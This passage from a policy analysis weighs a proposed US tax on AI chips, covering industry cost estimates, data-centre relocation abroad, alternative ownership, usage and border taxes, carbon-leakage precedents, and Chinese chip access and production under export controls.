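| Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, with their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% | Delay or relocation |
| Developers and AI-only operators, with borrowed money | 30% | 40% | 12% | Delay, relocation or cancellation |
| Other businesses and hosting companies | 10% | 20% | 2% | Delay or relocation |

More than half of the total comes from the second row. CCIA argues that these developers typically expect to earn 11 to 19 per cent a year on their own money, and that a 15.6 per cent rise in costs would use up roughly all of that margin. But this compares a one-time increase in cost with a yearly return. Suppose a project costs $100 and earns $10 a year, and the developer has borrowed $70 at 8 per cent interest. Ignoring depreciation, the developer earns about 15 per cent a year on its own $30. If the project costs 15.6 per cent more and the developer borrows the same proportion,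 its return falls to about 10 per cent. Losing a third of the return could well stop the project, but it is a much smaller loss than CCIA suggests, and it would be smaller still if a shortage of data centres let the developer charge higher rents.

CCIA's forecasts for milder tariffs imply different elasticities. A 10 per cent tariff would amount to a 6.2 per cent tax on construction and affect about 10 per cent of the plans, an elasticity of 1.6. If the government also exempted servers, the tax would be 1.9 per cent, and the loss of output that CCIA expects implies an elasticity of about 1.9. In these forecasts, small taxes therefore do more damage per percentage point than large ones. This is hard to reconcile with CCIA's view that projects become unviable once costs pass a threshold, since a small tax should leave most of them well below it.

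CCIA also assumes that buyers pay nearly the whole tariff. In the two-region model, sellers absorb 62 per cent of a tax when the supply elasticity is 0.2. If that held for all the imported equipment, the 15.6 per cent tax would raise the price paid by companies building data centres by about 6 per cent. By CCIA's reckoning, they would then change about 10 per cent of their plans instead of 20 per cent.

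The total of 20 per cent, or about $450 billion, combines relocation, delay and cancellation. This makes sense for CCIA's purpose, because American output falls whether a company builds in Canada or does not build at all, but the effect on world compute differs. If companies relocated all $450 billion of construction, world compute would be unchanged. If they relocated none of it and nobody else bought the chips, world compute would be about 14 per cent lower at the end of the period, assuming a US share of 72 per cent. Some of that loss would be temporary, since CCIA expects outright cancellation only in the second row, which is worth at most $270 billion. Even when a company cancels a building, a buyer abroad may still buy the chips meant for it.

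Relocation also makes leakage worse than in the two-region model. In that model, demand in B rises only because the price falls. A company that moves its data centre to B adds to demand there even if the price stays the same.

In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) raised its estimate of the investment at risk to about $900 billion for 2027 to 2031. The effective tax is still 15.6 per cent, and the estimate rose mainly because companies now plan to spend far more. If the affected share is still a fifth, their plans come to about $4.5 trillion, twice the base that CCIA used in June. The higher estimate is therefore not evidence that companies would react more strongly to a tariff.

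CCIA's October analysis also shows why the dollar value of imports is a poor measure of compute. The number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. One new machine may have far more computing power than several old ones, but a shortage can also raise a machine's price without making it more powerful.

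ITIF applies its earlier forecast of a 26 per cent fall in chip purchases to a much smaller base, the $48.1 billion of semiconductors that entered the United States as separate products in 2025. It therefore expects purchases to fall by $12.5 billion. This base excludes chips that arrive inside servers, as most AI chips do. ITIF still expects a 25 per cent tariff to lower economic growth by 0.19 per cent in the first year, not far from the annual loss of 0.29 per cent of output in CCIA's June analysis. The two figures are close by coincidence, because ITIF's loss comes from the whole economy having less computing equipment to work with, while CCIA's comes from companies spending less on construction.

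The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied the same question with funding from CCIA, so its work is not an independent check. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that 54 cents of every dollar spent on a data centre goes on chips. In its highest forecast, a 100 per cent tariff would add $1.44 trillion to a build-out of $2.7 trillion. That figure assumes that every chip is taxed. Taxing only imports, which CSIS itself puts at 60 per cent of chips, would reduce the extra cost to about $860 billion. With only imports taxed, a 25 per cent tariff would add about 8 per cent to the cost of a data centre, roughly half of CCIA's figure. CSIS does not estimate how much a tariff would reduce construction.

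Its comparison of exemptions is more useful. Exempting chips but not the products that contain them would reduce the burden by only about 20 per cent, because about four-fifths of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other goods. Exempting companies that have plants in the United States, or have promised to build them, would add very little to the cost of American AI data centres, even if the tariff nominally covered every semiconductor, because Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all made such commitments. This is close to the policy Lutnick described in September.

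## Would AI companies build abroad to avoid the tax, and could the tax follow them?

An AI company can buy its chips outside the country where it is based, unlike the companies in the two-region model. Its researchers can stay in San Francisco and send their training jobs over the internet to a data centre in Finland that the company owns or rents. The chips go from Taiwan to Finland without passing through an American port, so nobody owes the import tax on them. After training, the company can also serve American customers from Finland. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), notes that the extra delay over such distances hardly matters for most uses of AI today, though it would for self-driving cars or live translation.

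If AI companies gave up nothing by building abroad, an import tax on chips would push their computing out of American data centres without delaying their models. How close the actual effect comes to this depends on what they would give up.

### How much American companies have abroad

In 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China 14 per cent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. The European Union has less than 5 per cent.

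The largest sites are especially concentrated in the United States. By the count of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has computing power equal to about 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of 818,000. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle. A lab that wanted to train its next model in Europe at a site of that size would have to wait for someone to build one.

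American companies are still building abroad. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, reports that Amazon's cloud division will invest €18 billion in Germany next year, part of it in data centres, and that Google has committed €13 billion to Finland. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts planned projects in the Gulf at $153 billion. Southeast Asia's main data centre cluster is in the Malaysian state of Johor, where Chinese companies also rent computing power. According to ITIF, Brazil and Mexico are the newest places to attract investment.

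### Is the tax worth moving for?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, it is worth about $10 billion over its life. The first four rows below show their estimates of how much various setbacks would reduce that value. The last two rows extend their figures to a 25 per cent chip tax.

| Setback for a 100-megawatt US data centre | Lifetime value lost |
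|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| 25% tax on chips alone | about $520 million |
| 25% tax on all computing equipment | about $770 million |

The figure in the last row is based on an estimate by New Street Research, an investment firm that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, that computing equipment costs about seven times as much per year as electricity. A 25 per cent tax on the equipment would therefore cost 1.75 times the electricity bill, which is $441 million over the centre's life (second row). The figure for chips alone is about two-thirds of the result, in line with CSIS's estimate of the share of spending that goes on chips. Both figures are rough, and both are well above the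 study's own tariff estimate, partly because that tariff covers only servers assembled in Taiwan.

They also count the whole tax. Chip sellers would probably absorb part of it by lowering their prices, but buyers abroad would get the lower price too, so a company that moves would still save the full 25 per cent. It would have less reason to leave only if sellers gave American buyers a special discount.

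Avoiding the tax would thus justify a delay of 11 to 17 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If speed were the only other consideration, the tax would not be enough to send a company to Germany, which is 18 months slower than the United States, but it might be enough to send one to Britain, which is 10 months slower. The Emirates would be two months faster. In the same model, a year's delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, and a 25 per cent tax would do about as much damage.

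The model counts the rent that idle months would have earned, but a frontier lab that gets its chips late may also lose customers to a rival with better AI. It would therefore probably pay the tax on any American site that could open sooner than one abroad, and move the work that can wait overseas. So the companies whose progress the tax is meant to slow are the most likely to stay and pay it.

Neither ITIF nor CCIA has measured how much investment a tax would send abroad. Host governments could increase the flow by offering tax breaks. Cui (2023), in *The Mirage of Mobile Capital*, reviews the research and finds very little evidence that countries set effective tax rates to attract productive investment. AI data centres may be an exception. India has offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could be worth more than half a billion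 dollars for a 100-megawatt site. Together with an American chip tax, the holiday would make building in India more than $1 billion more attractive relative to Texas than it is now.

### What limits relocation

Electricity supply is the tightest limit on building abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast that AI data centres will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. 100 gigawatts drawn continuously is about 880 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the electricity the Gulf states generated in 2023. The Gulf could host a few very large data centres, but not the whole American build-out.

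The Emirates are also a dangerous place to build data centres. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres there and damaged another in Bahrain. If the war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would fall from first place in the model to sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States. A 25 per cent American tax on computing equipment would close that gap almost exactly. Companies that build abroad also risk having their intellectual property stolen. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that a company that chose a site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone could lose far more to such theft than it saved.

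The US government can also block chip exports. It has required a licence to export advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department imposed new restrictions on overseas AI facilities to keep Chinese companies from using them. Deutscher reports that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response. If a government taxed chips at home and was slow to license exports, its companies would have few places to build without paying the tax.

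Local opposition to data centres in the United States, however, gives companies a reason to build abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and another survey in which local opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. If that opposition delayed American projects by a year, a company would save over $1 billion in delay costs and tax by building abroad.

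A company that decided to move abroad on the day the tax began would wait about two years for a new site to open, and meanwhile it would still need chips for its half-finished buildings in Texas. Most relocation would therefore come in the third year or later.

### Carbon pricing as a test case

Economists have studied a similar problem for two decades. The European Union makes power stations and factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and a steelmaker could avoid the cost by producing outside the EU. Leakage has the same meaning here as it does for chips, but applies to emissions instead of compute.

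Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 310 predictions from 25 studies that used computer models of the world economy. Most put leakage between 5 and 25 per cent, with a mean of 14. In many such models, much of the leakage comes through fuel markets. Countries with a carbon price burn less coal and oil, the world price falls, and other countries burn more. Similarly, if American companies bought fewer chips, the price of chips would fall and foreign buyers would buy more.

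Later studies mostly found no relocation. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) examined the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region between 2007 and 2014. The 261 companies subject to the permits had not shifted emissions out of Europe more than the rest had, even in energy-intensive industries. This is good evidence about relocation, since multinationals can move production more easily than other companies. It is weak evidence about leakage through fuel prices, because those affect both groups alike.

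Studies of trade are less reassuring. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that after countries took on emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the carbon emitted in making the goods they imported from countries without targets rose by about 8 per cent.

Electricity is the closest match to compute, because a power company can serve the same customers from a plant in another state. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, studied the carbon market that a group of north-eastern American states started in 2009, where permits cost only a few dollars a tonne. Coal plants inside the group generated less, gas plants in neighbouring states generated more, and the added emissions outside the group offset about half of the cut inside it. Generation could shift without new construction because the power lines and spare plants already existed.

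The European result depended on conditions that a chip tax would lack. For most of the period a permit cost less than €20 a tonne, and manufacturers received most of theirs free, usually on condition that they kept the plant open. A 25 per cent tax on the largest item in a data centre's budget is a much stronger reason to move. Steel and cement are also heavy and therefore expensive to ship, and their makers had already invested in plants that last for decades. AI companies replace their chips about every four years and are still choosing sites for most of the capacity they will own in 2030. In the short run, though, empty data centres with power are scarce everywhere, so there is no foreign equivalent of Pennsylvania's idle gas plants. A low figure like Europe's is plausible for the first two years of a chip tax, and something nearer the electricity result after that, unless the tax follows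 the companies abroad.

### Taxing the owner

A government can tax its own companies on the chips they own anywhere in the world. President Trump proposed something close to this on 20 November 2026, when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a planned site in Finland and gave no details of how the tax would work. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) also notes that he had not yet told his own officials. Trump wants more data centres in the United States, not slower AI, but a tax like this would also close off building abroad, the main way to avoid a tax on chip imports.

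Suppose an American company installs 100,000 chips in Finland at $30,000 each, for a total of $3 billion. A 25 per cent US import tax would raise nothing from them. A US ownership tax at the same rate would raise $750 million, the same as if the chips were in Texas. If Finland had its own 10 per cent chip tax, the United States could credit the $300 million paid there and collect the remaining $450 million.

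Few companies would need to file. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Taxing these five on their worldwide holdings would cover nearly as much compute as there is in the United States. Deutscher points out that it might be hard to define an AI data centre under Trump's version, since Amazon's foreign sites run ordinary software alongside AI. Counting chips instead of buildings avoids this problem.

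Ownership is easier to change. The company could sell the Finnish site to a British cloud firm and rent it back. The same researchers would use the same chips, but the tax would fall from $750 million to zero. Moving the parent company abroad is harder. Since 2004, American law has generally treated a company that moves its legal home abroad as still American if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new company. But a start-up can begin abroad, and Irwin and colleagues acknowledge evidence that high tax rates affect where innovative firms settle.

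### Taxing the use of compute

The government could deal with the sale to the British firm by taxing whoever uses the chips. Every company based in the United States would pay the tax on each hour of computing it used, at home or abroad, on its own or rented machines.

An hourly charge of roughly 30 cents per chip would match the 25 per cent tax. That tax is $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, and the chip would run for about 24,500 hours if it lasted four years and was in use 70 per cent of the time, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. A lab that trained a model on all 100,000 chips for 90 days would use 216 million chip-hours and owe about $65 million, whoever owned the chips. Under Irwin and colleagues' token tax, it would owe nothing for the training run.

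Compute use is harder to measure than ownership. A lab that rents compute has invoices, which auditors can compare with the cloud provider's records. Irwin and colleagues note that the large cloud companies already log how much compute each customer uses and whether it is for training or answering requests. But a British provider has no duty to show its logs to American tax officers, and a lab running its own chips in Finland has no such invoices. For these cases, Irwin and colleagues suggest registers of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, both of which still need research.

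The unit the tax uses to measure chips also matters. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic and cautions that real performance differs from chip to chip. If the tax used that unit, companies would buy chips that perform better than their rating, and designers would start to make them.

A lab could also have an independent foreign company train the model and then buy a licence to it. The government could treat the lab as the user if the lab ordered the training or supplied the methods, much as tax authorities already look past the legal form of arrangements between related companies. It could not do this if the foreign company had developed the model on its own account.

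### A border charge on cloud services

A border adjustment puts imports under the same tax as domestic products. The EU has applied one to carbon since January 2026. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity owe a charge for the emissions from producing these goods, at the price of a European permit, less any carbon price already paid abroad. If an importer cannot document the emissions, officials use a default figure. Branger and Quirion found that border adjustments reduced mean predicted leakage from 14 per cent to 6 per cent.

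The charge on compute would apply to cloud services bought from untaxed countries. Suppose an American bank buys 500,000 chip-hours from a data centre in Canada at $2 an hour, for a total of $1 million. At a tax of 30 cents per chip-hour, the bank owes $150,000. If Canada already charges 10 cents, the bank deducts $50,000 and pays $100,000. If the Canadian provider refuses to report its hours, the bank is taxed on a default number of hours, which the government would set high enough to make reporting worthwhile.

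The charge would apply to foreign suppliers as well as American ones, which neither of the other taxes does. But it would cover only what Americans buy. A lab that trains a model in Canada for its own use isn't importing a service in the ordinary sense, so the law would have to treat the training as an import. When the lab sells access to the finished model, the government could charge for a share of the training based on the share of sales made in the United States. A lab that used 216 million chip-hours and made 60 per cent of its sales there would owe about $39 million. It would then have an incentive to attribute the expensive training to the version it sells in Europe.

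Steelmakers can do something similar by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, but customs officers can weigh the steel. An AI model's answer arrives over the internet, and nothing in it indicates how much computing produced it. Irwin and colleagues describe how providers can misreport the tokens they process, substitute a cheaper model, or use reasoning that the customer never sees.

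Many border adjustments also refund the tax on exports. That would be a mistake for a government trying to slow AI, because every American data centre serving foreign customers would have the tax refunded. But without the refund, those data centres would lose business to untaxed competitors, which is one way compute moves abroad.

Other governments might retaliate. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened several European countries with tariffs when they taxed digital services. A smaller ally that put a border charge on American cloud services could expect a similar threat. The United States has less to fear from retaliation, but it would need foreign providers' records to calculate the charge, and the providers' governments could order them not to share those records.

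## Could rivals get the chips a tax frees, or make their own?

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, so a chip that an American company gives up matters more if it goes to China than if it goes to a country such as Sweden. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

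Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China about half that share, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate is based on chipmakers' sales to Chinese customers, so it leaves out smuggled chips, which come to roughly another 3 per cent. The 10 per cent figure comes from customs and production records, which can reveal chips that no one declared as sales to China. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Adding smuggled chips raises the ownership figure to between 8 and 9 per cent. The rest of the gap could be due to the later date of the customs figures or to chips in China that belong to foreign companies.

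Neither figure includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If an American cloud company owns a chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip counts as Malaysian by location and American by ownership, even when engineers in Beijing are using it.

### What China can buy, smuggle and rent

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to ship chips to China from a third country, or to sites abroad that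 Chinese companies own (Federal Register, 2026).

Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers and let ByteDance and Tencent order up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing has been stricter. In July, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that Beijing would allow limited purchases, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, and told companies that they could ship chips to Hong Kong. Shipping there satisfies both governments because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it, while the territory lies outside the mainland's customs border.

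About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have piled up in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

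These numbers are hard to reconcile. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites reports that China could buy H200s for $27,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion pays for about 90,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Either Nvidia shipped most of the stockpile in earlier quarters or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

When the United States announced the H200 sales, McGuire warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. Deliveries to the mainland have been a small fraction of three million, mainly because Beijing held them back.

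Smugglers have brought far more into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, and close to what the American lab xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would have been smuggled in. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000.

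These estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so if the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as reported, Beijing could increase that total by about a third by letting those chips in.

Rented compute is the least certain quantity. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million, so the upper figure would mean that Chinese customers rent more than half of their compute. The true amount is probably much nearer the lower figure, which would still be as much as the median estimate for smuggled compute.

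Until recently, it was mostly legal for Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia that they were not allowed to own. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips by using them remotely.

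Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene has more than a thousand times as much. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. Centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue to operate without one, the United States may stop them from getting more chips.

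A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It could use them to answer customers' requests, but they would help little with training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Lutnick judged that these countries carry a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American-owned companies are exempt there if the exporter reports the shipments.

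Congress may go further. In early December it was weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Controls written into law would last longer than those set by an administration. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and the November rule formally repealed most of it. A chip tax meant to last for years could still be in force after several such policies have ended.

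### The chips China makes

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's are also much faster. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The uncertainty range extends to 6 per cent at the end most favourable to Huawei. McGuire's forecast for 2026, based on the two companies' published plans, was under 3 per cent, or about 4 per cent if Huawei made twice as many chips as most analysts expected.

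High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on how many chips Huawei can finish. An AI chip constantly reads a model's numbers from memory, so its processor sits idle if the memory is slow. The United States began controlling HBM exports to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's output for 2026, few of the chips use Chinese HBM.

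| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory that Chinese plants already make in volume |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips therefore use no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes a request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The chip is less suited to the next stage, when the model generates its answer and must repeatedly read its numbers from memory.

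Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output by then. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese plants could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips are also weaker because of how they are manufactured. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can make up some of the difference by using larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain defects, so SMIC has to throw more of them away. Huawei's best Ascend chip of 2026 does 8-bit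 arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in a system it plans to ship this year. How well this works depends on its software, which is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek, one of China's leading labs, tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A large Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

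The research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China's factories. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Using all of that capacity for Ascends would yield tens of millions of processors a year. They concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Huawei's production and that, with enough HBM, Huawei could build more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Without more foreign HBM, they expected fewer than 1 million.

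Epoch AI also regards memory as the bottleneck, so the two forecasts differ mainly on how much would change if China solved that problem. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that a 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100. Five million 910Cs would therefore do the work of 3 million H100s, or 13 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output. China would gain enormously, but Huawei would remain far behind. Patel and colleagues also underestimated how well Huawei could manage without HBM. They dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei has since built half of its 2026 chips around it.

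The memory shortage should ease towards the end of the decade. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most four-fifths of Nvidia's output today. If a chip tax began in 2027, Chinese production would therefore be small at first but much larger in the tax's fourth year.

### How a tax and export controls work together

To add export controls to the two-region model, suppose the world's chipmakers sell 20 million H100-equivalents a year. American companies buy 14.4 million, or 72 per cent. Buyers in allied and neutral countries take 5.2 million. Chinese companies get 400,000, the most the two governments allow, and would buy more if they could.

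The United States then introduces a 25 per cent tax on chips entering the country. With the same elasticities as before (1.3 for demand and 0.2 for supply), the price that sellers receive falls by about 13 per cent. American companies buy 1.5 million fewer H100-equivalents. Factories make 0.5 million fewer, and the other million goes to allied and neutral buyers. China gets no more than before, because its purchases are limited to a set number of chips, whatever the price.

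That million is more than Huawei's output in 2026, and if it all went to China, it would increase the country's end-2025 stock of compute by half. Export controls change who gets the chips in this example, but leakage is about 65 per cent with or without them.

Prices in China suggest that the limits do restrict supply. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university bought two H200s in October for 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000. That is more than double the $27,000 in IFP's account, though a buyer of two chips pays more per chip than a buyer of thousands. If Nvidia cut its price by 13 per cent, the university would probably still pay about $60,000, and the importer would keep the difference of about $3,400.

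A tax would help China more if Chinese companies could buy as many licensed chips as they wanted. Suppose Beijing lifts its restrictions, Nvidia resumes shipments, and a Chinese company plans to buy 50,000 H200s at $27,000 each. An American tax then lowers the price to about $23,600. If the company's price elasticity of demand is 1.3, it buys about 59,500 chips, well under the 100,000 the US allows it. It gets 19 per cent more chips for 4 per cent more money.

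When Chinese companies can buy freely, they and American companies face the same price except for the tax. The ratio of American to Chinese purchases therefore falls by 25 per cent (1.25^−1.3 ≈ 0.75), however supply responds. If a quota fixes China's purchases, only American purchases change, and the ratio falls by 11 per cent. A binding quota thus prevents more than half of the tax's effect on the ratio.

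The discount on the H200 might be smaller in practice. The chip is old, and IFP reports that demand for new H200s has been falling since early 2025. If American companies buy few of them, a tax on their purchases cannot lower the price much. Prices would fall most for the newest chips, which China cannot legally buy.

The January licensing rule puts American buyers first, so if a tax shortened their queue, Nvidia would find it easier to get approval for sales to China. A US tax meant to slow AI might therefore increase chip sales to China, unless the government also changed the rule.

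Rivals can also benefit from cheaper chips by renting them. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents out chips at $2 an hour each, and chips make up 54 per cent of its costs, the share CSIS estimates for American data centres. If chips become 13 per cent cheaper, the centre's costs fall by about 7 per cent, and competition could bring the rent down to about $1.86. At that price, a Chinese lab that spends $100 million a year would get nearly 54 million chip-hours instead of 50 million, equivalent to about 400 more chips running all year.

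But the lab would be using about 6,000 chips, and under the November rule a data centre without a licence can provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of only about 760 H100s, so the lab would have to spread its work over eight or more unconnected sites. It would save money on serving customers, but it could not use those chips together to train a large model. Before November, a US chip tax would have made Chinese training runs abroad cheaper. It might still do so, depending on how strictly BIS enforces the rule and how many licences it grants.

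Smugglers might gain the most. They buy chips at the world price in places such as Malaysia and sell them in China, where they can get one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. A tax would lower their buying price and put more chips in the countries they buy from, while scarcity in China would keep their selling price high. BIS now requires licences for Malaysia and the four other countries to curb this trade, but smugglers could move to countries where they don't need one.

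A tax on American purchases would therefore make export controls more valuable, because more chips would be for sale outside the United States at a lower price. Controls on China would not make the tax more effective, though, because they do not stop American companies from using the displaced chips in Finland or Canada.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Opponents of export controls often argue that China will respond by building the chips it cannot buy. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 came too late because Chinese-made chips had already taken the market.

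Sales figures support part of this. In 2024, about 1 million Nvidia chips reached China legally, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Within about a year, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new compute, at least on paper. Epoch AI attributes this shift to the pause in official Nvidia exports after the United States tightened its controls on the H20.

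Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Its software could also improve if more customers used its chips. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from years of fixing faults that AI companies found, and Epoch AI describes how Chinese labs could now help Huawei in the same way. They have done little of this so far because they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

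But Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise because Nvidia sells less there, even if China has no more chips. The US ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while US limits on lithography machines and HBM keep it from serving them all. Patel and colleagues attribute most of the gap between fewer than 1 million Ascend chips and more than 5 million to the shortage of memory, and they conclude that the controls have worked. McGuire adds that Huawei's published plans showed its new 2026 chip performing worse than its best 2025 chip. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, more demand raises its profits but not its output. Those profits can pay for factories that open years later, so if controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking, the effect should show mainly after 2028.

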